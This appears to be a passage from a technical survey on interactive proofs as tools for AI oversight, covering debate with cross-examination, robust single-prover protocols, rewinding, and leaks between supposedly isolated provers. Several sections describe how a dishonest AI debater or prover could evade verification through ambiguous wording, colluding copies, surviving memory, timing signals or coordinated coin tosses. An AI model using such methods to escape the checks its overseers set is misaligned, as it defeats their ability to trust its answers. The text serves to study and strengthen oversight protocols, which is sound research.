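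Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, as saying that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This rule of thumb applies to claims that rest on human judgement. ResCertify, for example, doesn't need to relativise because the rules of resolution are fully written out.

### One changed answer

Multi-prover proofs fail even for some coNP claims relative to the oracle that Fortnow and colleagues found in 1988. A coNP claim is a claim that an NP problem has no solution, for example that nobody can colour a certain map with three colours.

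Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) showed in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that almost every oracle causes the same trouble, not just one built for the purpose. A random oracle answers each question yes or no by coin toss and repeats that answer if asked again. Given such an oracle, with probability 1, single-prover proofs can't reach all of PSPACE, and multi-prover proofs can't reach all of NEXP.

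Suppose the claim is that the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the 2²⁰ questions that are 20 bits long. A computer with little memory can settle this by asking every question and counting the yes answers. Now suppose that a verifier asks the oracle at most 1,000 questions, and that when the claim is true, some provers can convince the verifier with probability above 2/3.

The verifier asks the average question with probability below 0.1%, so there is some question it almost never asks. If we change the oracle's answer to that question, the claim becomes false. But the provers can behave as before, and the verifier sees a difference only if it asks that question. It therefore still accepts with probability about 2/3 or more, but soundness requires that probability to be below 1/3.

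Chang and colleagues write out the proof for one prover and say that it extends easily to several. Isolating the provers makes no difference, because the cheating provers in this argument only do what honest provers would do with a slightly different oracle.

People's answers have patterns, unlike those of a random oracle, and a protocol might exploit those patterns. The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle, but not one that relies on a known feature of the answers.

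### What an honest opponent adds

Debate handles the same claim easily, by the method that Canetti and colleagues use to add up terms. Alice states the number of yes answers in each half of the list, and an honest Bob points to a half where her number is wrong. After 20 rounds, one question remains, and the verifier puts it to the oracle. The method works for any oracle because the verifier only asks the oracle real questions. Similar halving lets debate settle every problem in PSPACE.

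Chang and colleagues also describe a version without Bob, in which the verifier picks a half by tossing a coin. If the prover is lying, the verifier picks a half with a false number with probability at least 1/2 in each round, so over 20 rounds the verifier catches the lie with probability at least 1/2²⁰.

This is enough to establish any claim in PSPACE relative to any oracle, if the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2. But the two probabilities can be extremely close. To be 99% sure of catching a lie that shows up only once in 2²⁰ runs, the verifier would need nearly five million runs, whereas an honest Bob exposes the lie in one. Each extra round doubles the number of runs the verifier needs.

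### Questioning copies of a debater

Halving works only if the judge can understand the claim at each stage. Barnes and colleagues limited each argument in their physics debates to 250 characters, and found that a dishonest debater could exploit vague wording. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and so the water spills over. The debater could then say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice if the opponent attacked the first part of the argument, or the ice and the air if the opponent attacked the second.

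Their remedy was cross-examination, which works as follows:

1. Bob picks something that Alice wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of Alice, as she was just after writing it, answers the question. The copy hasn't seen anything that happened since, including Bob's objections and the answers of other copies.
3. Bob may put the question to several copies, perhaps ten, and quote whichever answer he likes in his argument. The judge sees only what he quotes.

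Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about prime numbers. Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When Bob objects, she says that five of them are no greater than 10, although there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. To defend this count, she says there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but she has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only one is 7, so her second number is wrong.

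Without cross-examination, Alice can wait to see which objection Bob raises and then choose the meaning that avoids it. With cross-examination, Bob asks a copy of Alice to define "between 5 and 10" in symbols. The copy doesn't know which objection he is planning, and it replies that the number must be greater than 5 and at most 10, so Bob objects to the count. If Alice later changes her meaning, he quotes the copy. The judge only has to check whether there are two primes from 6 to 10.

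Bob could have asked Alice herself about a single vague word before choosing his objection. He needs copies of her when an argument contains more ambiguities than the debate has room to settle.

### An answer too long to write down

Suppose Alice claims that three colours are enough for an exponentially large map generated by a short program, the earlier example of a problem in NEXP. She can't write out the colouring. If Bob asks her about one region after another, she can choose each colour to fit her previous answers, without having a complete colouring in mind.

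Cross-examination takes away this freedom. Bob names two neighbouring regions that he says have the same colour. The verifier runs the program to confirm that they are neighbours, then asks one copy of Alice for the first region's colour and another copy for the second's. It rejects the claim if the colours match.

If the claim is true, an honest Alice settles on a correct colouring before anyone copies her, and all her copies answer from it, so Bob can't find a clash. If the claim is false, copies that always give the same answer about a region define a colouring that must have a clash somewhere, and an honest Bob names that clash. Barnes and colleagues argue that he can predict the copies' answers because he and Alice are instances of the same model.

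Alice's copies might try to avoid this by each choosing colours at random. But the colours they name most often for each region also form a colouring, which must have a clash. With three colours to choose from, a copy names the most common one for a region at least a third of the time. If Bob puts each question to ten copies, he gets both clashing answers with probability at least 1 − 2 × (2/3)¹⁰, or about 96.5%. Asking repeatedly doesn't help him attack a true claim, because the copies of an honest Alice all give the same answer.

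Barnes and colleagues sketch a similar argument for a computation of 2ⁿ steps whose memory is too large for the judge to read. The copies can report any single bit of the memory at any step. Bob halves the computation n times, until Alice is defending one wrong step, and then asks the copies for the few bits involved.

The 1990 proof of MIP = NEXP needs algebra because the verifier has to find the flaw without help. In cross-examination, Bob points to the flaw, so the rules the verifier checks can include questions to a human judge.

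### Isolated copies and an honest opponent

Cross-examination needs both isolated copies and an honest opponent. If Bob is lying too, he can name two regions that don't clash, or never question Alice at all. Then nobody uses the copies to find the flaw, even if they are perfectly isolated. In the primes example, the judge would accept that there are nine.

If Bob is honest but the copies can communicate, the second copy finds out which colour the first copy named and picks a different one. The colours always differ, however many pairs of neighbours Bob chooses, and Alice never needs a complete colouring.

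The copies mustn't share secrets either, although the provers in a multi-prover proof may. Suppose Alice has many false colourings, each with a clash in a different place, and secretly picks one at random before anyone copies her. Her copies all answer from that colouring, but Bob doesn't know where the clash is and may have no practical way of finding it. Barnes and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each debater knows everything the other knows.

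This assumption may make training unstable. A dishonest Alice does best when her copies agree with each other but Bob, who is also a copy, can't predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and a team loses if its members play different moves. They think cross-examination, treated as a game, has no equilibrium. That would be a serious problem for a safety case that depends on training the debaters to reach one.

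Cross-examination is also hard to test on people because they can't be copied. Barnes and colleagues suggest using teams of two, with one member of each team waiting outside. If a debater suspects an opponent of changing an answer to suit the later argument, the opponent's partner comes in, reads only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then tries to guess which answer came from the person who was outside, and a correct guess wins the debate. They hadn't tried this when they proposed it. One reader pointed out that a team with less than an even chance of winning could make a baseless challenge and win half the time by guessing.

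### Copies in doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues later added cross-examination to doubly-efficient debate. Both debaters and the verifier can query independent copies of either debater, and the copies can't communicate. With language models, a developer can run several copies or, using fewer resources, query one model after removing the earlier messages from its input.

Cross-examination saves the verifier time. Without it, the verifier's time in the protocol grows with the amount of memory the computation uses. With it, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob gives the position of a supposed mistake, and the verifier checks only that position. The verifier's time then depends on the length of one question to the judge and on the logarithm of the number of steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses the same idea to reduce how much of a debate the judge has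 to read. Alice simulates the verifier's computation, Bob points to an error in it, and the verifier checks that one place.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use copies to produce the random numbers that settle uncertain judgements, as in the review of caffeine studies. A copy of Bob and a copy of Alice each supply a number between 0 and 1, and z is the fractional part of the sum. The answer is yes if z is no greater than the probability Alice stated. If one copy chooses its number at random and the other can't see that number, z is random too.

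Suppose Alice correctly states a 30% chance of a yes, but wants the answer to be yes every time. If Alice's copy can see that Bob's copy sent 0.37, it replies with 0.73. The sum is 1.10, so z is 0.10 and the answer is yes. Alice's copy can do this at every step. An appeal to the judge wouldn't expose it, because the verifier checks only whether Alice stated the right probability.

Even the coin toss needs both isolation and an honest debater. If the copies are isolated but both debaters are lying, the debaters can agree in advance that each copy will send 0. Then z is always 0 and every answer is yes, whatever probability Alice states.

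### What the verifier needs for each class of claims

The table compares what a verifier needs in the two settings.

| Claims to check | Rules written out in full | Any oracle allowed |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover, who may lie | Two competing debaters, one of them honest |
| NEXP | Two isolated provers, who may both lie | Two competing debaters, one of them honest, with isolated copies to question |
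| RE | Two isolated provers who share unlimited quantum entanglement and may both lie | Two competing debaters, one of them honest, who can point to entries in tables of unlimited size |

RE is the class of problems for which a computer with unlimited time and memory could eventually confirm every yes answer. The RE row is mainly of theoretical interest, since no real system has unlimited memory. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a list from 2020, also puts debate with cross-examination above plain debate, but its results are only lower bounds. Because the debaters can swap sides, debate with cross-examination can also solve the opposite of any problem it solves, meaning the same problem with the yes and no answers exchanged. It must therefore solve some problems outside NEXP if, as most researchers expect, some problems in NEXP have opposites outside it.

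When any oracle is allowed, every entry relies on competition. The argument about an odd number of yes answers suggests that cooperating provers couldn't check all of PSPACE under any other set of rules if soundness has to hold even when they all lie. The argument applies however the verifier questions them, as long as the verifier can ask the oracle only a small share of the possible questions.

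Methods from multi-prover proofs might still improve debate. AISI lists this as an open problem for prover-estimator debate, which currently has neither counterarguments nor cross-examination.

### One prover and a tolerant computation

Chen and colleagues do not need an honest debater because they limit the kinds of claims they check. Their protocols, published in July 2026, have a single prover who may lie, so there is no other prover to isolate it from.

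Most of them require a robust computation. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Checking whether the number of yes answers is odd is not robust at all, because a single wrong answer reverses the result. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that, for much the same reason, no interactive proof can handle every computation that uses an oracle.

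The simplest of their protocols has three steps:

1. The prover carries out the computation and lists every question it put to the oracle, with the answers. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, after which it can't change an entry without breaking the cryptography.
2. The prover shows that the computation gives the claimed result if one takes the answers from the list. This step doesn't involve the oracle, so existing methods work.
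3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

Suppose a review relies on a million human judgements and its result holds even if 1% of them are wrong. If the prover claims a false result, more than 10,000 answers on its list must be wrong. If the verifier checks 200 entries, the chance that it misses all the wrong ones is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 460 checks, the chance is below 1%. The fingerprint prevents the prover from changing its answers to suit the questions, as isolation does in a multi-prover proof.

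The table gives their four main results, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. D is the depth of the computation (the length of its longest chain of dependent steps), and d is the number of stages in which it queries the oracle. The first two protocols have a soundness error of at most 2^(−σ).

| Assumption | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | σ/ε | D | any prover |
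| ε-robust, questions in d stages | σd/ε | dD | any prover |
| ε-robust, questions in any number of stages | 1/ε | constant | provers with limited computing power |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | constant | provers with limited computing power |

The first two protocols don't use cryptography, but they make the verifier do more work of its own. For a million judgements and a tolerance of 1%, this work is on the order of 10,000 times the depth of the computation.

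The last protocol doesn't need robustness. If the oracle's answers are values of a low-degree polynomial, the verifier can compare the prover's answers with the oracle at one random point, for the same reason as in the sum-check protocol. One can extend any database to such a polynomial, but the oracle must then answer at points that don't correspond to real questions, such as the study labelled (7, 12). The protocol therefore suits a database whose owner can calculate the extra values, but not a human judge.

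How far the approach applies to human judgement depends on how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that because people make mistakes, a result that depends on every answer being right is of little use. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people.

This can require many votes when one judgement decides the result, such as whether a certain line of a contract is acceptable. A majority vote on that line needs more than 20,000 votes to withstand 10,000 wrong answers out of a million. A computation with a tolerance of 1% can therefore include fewer than 50 such judgements. An honest debater could point to the one line that matters.

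Chen and colleagues did not test their protocols in practice and left open which realistic tasks are robust enough. The verifier also needs a description of the computation it is checking, so the protocols don't cover tasks that people don't know how to specify.

### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptographic fingerprint with a form of isolation. A verifier that controls the computer running the prover can save the prover's state and restore it later. The prover works out its long list of answers but doesn't send it. The verifier saves the state at that point, asks for one entry, restores the state and asks for another. The prover can't adapt an answer to the other questions, because restoring the state erases any record of them.

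Cross-examination uses copies in the same way, but here the verifier doesn't need an honest opponent to choose the questions. In a robust computation, a false result requires so many wrong answers that random checks can find one. For a tolerance of ε, the number of questions to the oracle is again proportional to 1/ε. After a one-time preparation step, the verifier's time depends mainly on ε and the lengths of the input and output, and hardly at all on the size of the computation.

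Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that put between 256 and about 67 million questions to an image classifier, which served as the oracle. The verifier typically needed to ask the classifier about 76 questions, with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Random checks can be this reliable with so few questions only if a false result requires about 30% of the answers to be wrong, so the test computations were probably very robust. The verifier took an eighth of the time needed to run the largest computation directly, but it was slower than direct computation when there were fewer than about seven million questions.

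The guarantee covers only provers that the verifier can fully rewind. Guan and colleagues warn that soundness fails if the prover can use external storage that keeps its contents when the verifier restores the prover's saved state. The prover could then record each question there and make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

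## When isolated provers exchange a few bits

Guan and colleagues' warning about external storage points to a problem for every protocol that relies on isolation. A little information may get through the barrier between the provers. The damage depends on how much gets through and on how the verifier asks its questions. A single leaked bit is enough to ruin the protocol in the four-point colouring game, but other protocols can tolerate many.

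### One bit in the colouring game

Lying provers who share only a plan pass a round of the four-point game with probability at most 11/12. Now suppose the points are numbered 1 to 4 and prover 1 sends prover 2 one bit, indicating whether prover 1's point is in the first half (1 or 2) or the second half (3 or 4). The provers answer as follows.

| Point | Prover 1's answer | Prover 2's answer if the bit means "first half" | Prover 2's answer if the bit means "second half" |
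|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red | green |
| 2 | blue | blue | green |
| 3 | red | green | red |
| 4 | blue | green | blue |

Suppose prover 1 gets point 1 and answers red. If prover 2 also gets point 1, it answers red and the colours match. If it gets point 2, it answers blue, and if it gets point 3 or 4, it answers green, so the colours differ. The same strategy works for prover 1's other three points, so the pair passes every round.

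Both of prover 2's lists are faulty colourings. One gives points 3 and 4 the same colour, and the other gives points 1 and 2 the same colour. From the leaked bit, prover 2 learns which half contains prover 1's point, but not which point it is, and picks the list whose fault is in the other half.

### What c bits can buy

There is a general limit on how much a leak can help. Suppose that two provers who exchange c bits pass a test with probability p. Isolated provers could imitate them by guessing the exchange:

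1. Before the questioning, the isolated provers use their shared random bits to write down a guess at the c bits.
2. When its question arrives, each prover works out which bits it would have sent if the other prover's bits were as guessed.
3. If those bits match the guess, the prover answers as it would have after a real exchange. If not, it answers anything.

For each pair of questions, only one exchange would really have taken place, and the guess is right with probability 1/2ᶜ. The isolated provers therefore pass with probability at least p/2ᶜ. But they can't pass more often than the value v of the game, so

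p ≤ 2ᶜ × v.

In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage*, Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall base much of their analysis on this argument.

The bound is useless for a single round of the colouring game, because 2 × 11/12 is more than 1. To withstand a leak of c bits, the verifier needs a test that isolated liars pass with probability well below 1/2ᶜ, which it can get by repeating the game.

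### More rounds

If a total of c bits leaks between lying provers, they pass t rounds in sequence with probability at most 2ᶜ × (11/12)ᵗ. Keeping the soundness error below 1% takes 53 rounds when nothing leaks and 133 rounds when 10 bits leak. Each further leaked bit adds about eight rounds.

The bound is loose here. When the rounds are played in sequence, a bit helps the provers only in the round when they exchange it, because they haven't seen the later questions. Ten bits can therefore help in at most ten rounds, and 63 rounds are enough. The table gives both figures for several leak sizes. They are direct calculations for the colouring game, not results from a published paper.

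| Bits leaked in total | Rounds that the 2ᶜ bound requires | Rounds needed if each bit leaks in a round fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 53 |
| 1 | 61 | 54 |
| 10 | 133 | 63 |
| 100 | 850 | 153 |

The last column assumes that the provers can't choose when to use the leak. If they can, silence carries information too. Prover 1 could send a pulse only when its point is in the second half, and prover 2 would take silence to mean the first half. Ten pulses would then last about 20 rounds on average. To apply the general bound to such a leak, one has to replace 2ᶜ with the number of different exchanges that could occur, counting silence as a signal.

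The total number of bits the provers exchange also has to stay limited as the verifier adds rounds. If one bit leaks in every round, dishonest provers always pass, however many rounds there are.

### All the questions at once

Playing the rounds in sequence takes time, and the provers have to stay isolated in every round. The verifier could instead send each prover its questions for all the rounds at once. This is called parallel repetition, and Fortnow and colleagues once wrongly assumed that it would multiply the probabilities.

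A game devised by Uriel Feige shows how badly that assumption can fail. *A Survey of Parallel Repetition and Projection Games* gives a version in which the verifier sends each prover a random bit. Each prover then names one of the two provers and states a bit. They win if they name the same prover and both state the bit that prover received. Isolated provers win half the time, because one of them has to guess. If one prover can send its bit to the other, they always win. That single bit doubles their chance of winning, which is the most the general bound allows.

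Now suppose that the verifier plays two copies of the game at once. Both provers name prover 1 in the first copy and prover 2 in the second. Each assumes that prover 1's bit in the first copy equals prover 2's bit in the second. This assumption is correct half the time, and when it is, they win both copies. Playing two copies therefore doesn't reduce the liars' chances of winning.

With enough copies, however, their chances do fall exponentially. Holenstein, in *Parallel Repetition*, simplified Raz's proof of this and gave an explicit bound. If a game has value v and there are s possible pairs of answers, then isolated provers win n copies at once with probability at most

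(1 − (1 − v)³/6000)^(n/log₂ s).

For the colouring game, v is 11/12 and s is 9. The formula guarantees an error below 1% only after about 151 million copies, or about 379 million if 10 bits leak. Holenstein didn't try to optimise the constant 6000, so the number of copies needed may be far smaller, though it is at least 53.

Some of the loss is real. Raz's *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games* discusses a close relative of the colouring game, in which the provers claim that two colours are enough for a ring with an odd number m of points. Lying provers fail a single round with probability proportional to 1/m, so the verifier can expect to catch them after about m sequential rounds, up to a constant factor. In parallel, their chance of failing grows only with the square root of the number of copies, so the verifier needs on the order of m² copies. For a ring of 1,001 points, that means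 millions of parallel copies instead of thousands of sequential rounds.

The guessing argument works for any number of provers, but it needs a repetition theorem. For more than two provers, researchers have proved for particular kinds of games that the chance of winning every repetition falls exponentially. *Parallel Repetition of k-Player Projection Games* (Liu and Minzer, 2023) proves this for games in which one prover's answer determines what the others may say. *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (Braverman and Minzer, 2026) proves it for games in which the verifier sums all the answers and compares the total with a target. A verifier that plays its rounds in sequence doesn't need these theorems.

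### How much leakage a proof can survive

Asadi and colleagues found in May 2026 that a leak between two provers need not reduce the range of claims they can prove. One-round proofs can still cover all of NEXP when any polynomial number of bits leaks in either direction, provided that the verifier knows a limit on the leak and makes its questions long enough.

The construction starts from a known one-round proof for NEXP in which isolated liars convince the verifier of a false claim with probability at most 1/2. Its questions are polynomially long, but each answer has only a fixed number of bits. The verifier runs N copies at once. By the repetition theorem, isolated liars pass all N with probability at most 2^(−γN), where γ is a positive constant. The answers need to be short because the theorem gets weaker as they get longer. A leak of c bits raises the bound to 2^(c − γN), so if N is 2c/γ,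 the soundness error is at most 2^(−c). Honest provers don't use the leak, so the verifier still accepts every true claim.

The same paper proves a similar result for provers who share entanglement, using a theorem from Jain and Kundu's *A direct product theorem for quantum communication complexity* (2021). Jain and Kundu had already shown, in a narrower setting, that a verifier can test whether two devices share entanglement even if the devices exchange a limited number of ordinary bits.

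Two provers lose their advantage once the leak is as long as a question, because prover 1 can then forward its whole question and the two count as one prover. With a fixed number of rounds, a single prover can prove only the claims in the class AM, which contains NP and which many researchers expect to equal it. Asadi and colleagues don't know exactly where between these extremes the advantage is lost. Their protocol for NEXP avoids the loss because its questions are longer than the leak by a polynomial factor.

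They suggest that real applications may not need to separate the provers physically if there is a predetermined limit on how much the provers can communicate. But the verifier needs a reason to believe the limit holds. An ordinary network link can carry a billion bits in a second, and the number of copies has to grow in proportion to the leak, so the theorem is more useful when the barrier between the provers leaks a little than when there is no barrier.

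### Leaks in one direction

Asadi and colleagues' other method applies when information can pass only from prover 1 to prover 2. This happens when the verifier gets prover 1's answer before sending prover 2 a question, and the provers can't communicate after that. The provers claim that some table satisfies a long list of rules, each involving k entries. The verifier uses the triangle check, with rules in place of sides and entries in place of corners. It asks prover 1 for all k entries in a random rule and prover 2 for one of them.

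By leaking c bits, prover 1 can tell prover 2 which of 2ᶜ prepared tables to answer from. With three bits, for example, it can choose among eight tables. If each table satisfies at most 1/16 of the rules, together they satisfy at most half.

At least half the time, then, the verifier picks a rule that none of the tables satisfies. Prover 1 must give values that satisfy the rule, so it contradicts prover 2's table in at least one of the k entries. The verifier checks that entry with probability at least 1/k, so it catches the lying provers with probability at least 1/(2k).

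The triangle doesn't meet this condition. A colouring with two colours can satisfy two of the three sides, so two colourings cover all three. One leaked bit therefore lets lying provers pass every time. The verifier needs problems in which a false claim breaks nearly every rule. Researchers can rewrite any problem in NP in this form, and a 2025 construction by Mitali Bafna and three co-authors does so with little increase in size.

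The table compares the protocols, where n is the size of the problem and c is the number of leaked bits. It leaves out constant factors, except for the 2 in the third row.

| Claims | Leaked bits | Direction | Length of questions | Length of answers | Soundness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXP | any polynomial number c | both | c × a polynomial in n | c | at most 1/2 |
| NP | any polynomial number c | both | c × log n | c | at most 1/2 |
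| NP | a fixed number | prover 1 to prover 2 | 2 log n, plus a term of order log log n | fixed | at most 3/4 |
| NP | log n | prover 1 to prover 2 | log n | slightly more than log n | close to 1 |

The protocols for NP are interesting because their questions are only O(log n) bits long. If the provers could talk freely, a verifier asking questions this short could check only problems it could already solve alone in polynomial time.

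Asadi and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of leaked bits, the guessing argument gives even shorter questions than the one-way method when each rule has two entries. The one-way method is more useful in the last row, where the rules have more entries. If log n bits leak, parallel repetition needs questions of length (log n)², while the one-way method keeps them proportional to log n. But the one-way method's soundness error approaches 1 as the problem grows, so the verifier has to repeat the protocol more often.

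The Sliding Scale Conjecture, from 1993, would remove this drawback if true. It states that a verifier can check claims in NP with a very small error by reading only a fixed number of entries in a suitable proof. This would imply that the protocol in the last row can have a fixed soundness error, so a proof that no such protocol exists would refute the conjecture.

### Timing

Provers can also communicate without a link between them. Suppose the verifier in the colouring game waits for prover 1's answer before it questions prover 2. Prover 1 can answer at once if its point is in the first half and pause if it is in the second. Prover 2 gets the one bit it needs by checking when its question arrives. If prover 2 could reliably distinguish 1,000 delays, prover 1 could send it about ten bits this way in every round.

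More rounds wouldn't help, because each one brings a new leak. Babai and colleagues recommend a fixed schedule, which closes the channel. The schedule depends only on the length of the claim, so prover 2's question arrives at the same moment whatever prover 1 does. They note that this doesn't reduce the range of claims the verifier can check. If an answer is late, the verifier can reject the claim, but it mustn't delay the next question.

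### Questions that carry answers

Crépeau and colleagues give a rule that keeps the verifier from carrying information between the provers. The verifier labels every message with the provers who may receive information from it:

1. A message from a prover gets only that prover's name.
2. A fresh random choice by the verifier gets both names.
3. Anything computed from earlier messages gets only the names that appear on all of them.
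4. The verifier sends a message to a prover only if the label includes that prover's name.

A question that depends on prover 1's answer doesn't have prover 2 on its label, so the verifier can't send it to prover 2. A message that combines private information from both provers has no names on its label, so the verifier can't send it to either. This stops the verifier from acting as the box that lets provers cheat without exchanging messages. Crépeau and colleagues add that the pattern of messages must be fixed in advance, because the pattern alone could reveal information.

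The rule doesn't protect the verifier's secrets. It would allow the verifier to tell both provers the same random number, so the protocol still has to specify which random choices each prover may see. In the colouring game, prover 2 mustn't learn prover 1's point from either the verifier or prover 1.

Some zero-knowledge proofs deliberately break the rule that the provers can't communicate. The verifier checks one of prover 1's answers by asking prover 2 the same question. A dishonest verifier might ask prover 2 a different question and learn something it shouldn't. To prevent this, prover 1 attaches a code to the question, the verifier carries both to prover 2, and prover 2 answers only if the code is valid. Crépeau and Yang point out that a dishonest prover 1 can replace the code with any message. Such a proof is therefore unsafe to use as a step in a larger protocol that needs the provers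 to stay isolated.

If the code is c bits long and prover 1 can't influence anything else that prover 2 receives, the code raises the liars' chances by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. A protocol would therefore remain sound with the code if its soundness error without it were far below 1/2ᶜ. For a 128-bit code, the error without the code would have to be below about 1 in 10⁴⁰ to leave an error of a few per cent with it.

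Crépeau and Yang propose a stricter arrangement with a separate verifier for each prover. These verifiers can agree on random questions beforehand but can't communicate during the questioning. Afterwards, another verifier reads all the conversations and gives the verdict. No verifier can carry a message between the provers, because none talks to both. Each verifier can still adapt its questions to its own prover's answers.

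### Memory as a leak

Memory can play the same role as a message. Suppose a verifier questions one prover, resets it, and questions it again, as in rewinding. If c bits of its memory survive the reset, the prover is in the same position as two provers, the first of which can leak c bits to the second.

The order of the questions then makes a large difference. If the verifier plays the colouring game one round at a time, a single bit of surviving storage lets the prover pass every round, because it can overwrite that bit each time. The verifier does better if it asks the first question of every round, resets the prover once, and then asks all the second questions. The prover then has only c bits for all the rounds together, and the parallel repetition theorem limits how much they can help.

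Asadi and colleagues suggest using this idea to test whether a single device is a quantum computer, relying on a limit on the device's memory instead of a cryptographic assumption. They concede that their bounds may not yet give a practical test, because ordinary computer memory is cheap.

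## Enforcing isolation by distance or by encryption

The verifier can prevent leakage by controlling the hardware, as with the cash machine that keeps a customer's two bank cards apart. The patent that Goldwasser and colleagues filed in April 1988 and obtained in May 1990 also covers a single card with two separate units. Together the cards or units prove that they hold the solution to a problem, which is to find the numbers in a long list that add up to a given target. The bank's table contains the list and the target but not the solution.

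If someone else controls the provers, however, the verifier needs a barrier between them that it can check from outside, and the speed of light provides one.

### Answering before a signal can arrive

Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond (ns), a billionth of a second, and no signal travels faster. Joe Kilian proposed in 1990 that verifiers could use this limit to isolate provers. Two verifiers who trust each other stand far apart, each beside one prover, and ask their questions at the same moment. If both answers arrive before light could have crossed the gap, neither answer can depend on the question put to the other prover. The verifiers need accurate clocks, a known distance between them, and questions that nobody else has seen in advance, but they don't need to know how the provers are connected.

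Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, put this into practice, and *Nature* published the work in 2021. Their provers claim that three colours are enough for a graph, and must prove it without revealing the colouring:

1. Before each round, the provers take a colouring with colours 0, 1 and 2 and swap the colours around at random. They split each point's colour into two random numbers that add up to it, ignoring multiples of 3.
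2. Each verifier sends its prover a line of the graph and a bit. The bit tells the prover whether to give the first or the second number for each end of the line.
3. In a fifth of the rounds, both provers get the same line but different bits. The verifiers add up the numbers and check that the two ends have different colours.
4. In the other rounds, both provers get the same bit and lines that share a point. The verifiers check that both gave the same number for that point.

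In each round, the verifiers see at most the colours at the two ends of one line, and the provers swap the colours again before the next round. With 5 × k rounds per line, lying provers who share only plans and random bits fool the verifiers with probability at most e⁻ᵏ. The graph had 588 points and 1,097 lines. The team chose k = 100, which required about 550,000 rounds and gave a soundness error below one in 10⁴³.

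In one run, the two verifier-prover pairs were 60 m apart, a distance light crosses in 200 ns, and every exchange took at most 192 ns. In another, they were 390 m apart, which light crosses in 1,300 ns, and the exchanges took 840 ns. Although the runs lasted about one and two seconds, the provers had to be isolated only for the fraction of a microsecond between each question and its answer.

The 192 ns figure leaves out at least 112 ns that Alikhani and colleagues attribute to the verifiers' own electronics. Including that delay would put the total over the 200 ns limit. Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, warn that subtracting such delays could let a cheating prover get around the limit. They subtracted none in their own experiment, where the pairs were 300 m apart.

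Ma, Kon and colleagues at JPMorganChase reduced the minimum distance to 30 m in *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (2025). They ran the test between two places 40 m apart in an office building in Singapore. In their design, a customer's bank card is one prover and the bank's computer is the other. The whole process took 1.4 seconds, of which the questioning took 0.04 seconds.

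All the experiments in the table aimed for a soundness error of e⁻¹⁰⁰.

| Experiment | Distance | Time light needs | Slowest reply | Rounds | Lying provers covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alikhani and colleagues, short | 60 m | 200 ns | 192 ns | 550,000 | those without entanglement |
| Alikhani and colleagues, long | 390 m | 1,300 ns | 840 ns | 550,000 | those without entanglement |
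| Ma and colleagues | 40 m | 133 ns | 100 ns | 600,000 | those without entanglement |
| Weng and colleagues | 300 m | 1,000 ns | 880 ns | 220,000 | entangled provers who start from a fixed colouring |

The provers of Alikhani and colleagues took only 8 ns to calculate an answer, and most of the delay came from the optical links. The team thinks that better hardware could reduce the distance between the provers to about a metre. A customer at a cash machine could then reach two slots at once and insert a chip into each, and the machine would need a fast clock instead of a shield between the slots.

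Enforcing isolation by distance only works for provers that answer very quickly. A prover that needed one second to answer would have to be about 300,000 km from its partner, more than three-quarters of the way to the Moon.

### A cheat in the middle

The honest provers also have to be close to the verifiers. Suppose the verifiers are 300 m apart and each honest prover is 150 m from its verifier. A question and its answer then take 1,000 ns in total to travel, so the verifiers must allow that long. A single cheating prover halfway between the verifiers hears both questions after 500 ns and can get both answers back in time.

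*Quantum Advantage in Proof Systems Without Entanglement* (Agaram, Spooner and Zheng, 2026) determines exactly when this kind of cheating is possible. Each verifier is the center of a ball whose radius is the distance to the nearest honest prover. If there are two balls that don't overlap, the verifiers can check every claim in NEXP. Otherwise, they can check only claims in PSPACE, as with a single prover. These results hold for any number of cheating provers in any positions.

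Long cables cause a similar problem. A verifier that allows extra time for a distant prover can't be sure that the prover is at the far end of the cable and not beside its partner. Weng and colleagues suggest using quantum signals to check where the provers are, but Agaram and colleagues note that no such check is secure against cheats who share unlimited entanglement.

Quantum messages can also make up for a bad arrangement. Agaram and colleagues found one in which ordinary messages allow proofs only for problems in PSPACE, but quantum messages allow them for at least all of EXP, provided that the cheaters share no entanglement beforehand. Quantum messages help because a cheater can't copy an unknown quantum state and send it to several places at once, as it could with an ordinary message.

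### Winning without a message

Even perfect timing only stops the provers from exchanging messages. The CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, shows what they can do without any. The verifier sends each prover a random bit. The provers win if they reply with different bits when both received a 1, and with the same bit otherwise, which is how the imaginary box that breaks two-prover commitments would reply.

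Provers who share only a plan can't win in all four cases. To win the three cases where at least one question is 0, they must give matching answers, so each prover has to give the same answer whether its question is 0 or 1. Their answers then also match when both questions are 1, and they lose that case. They can win the other three by always answering 0, so their best chance is 75%, with or without shared random bits.

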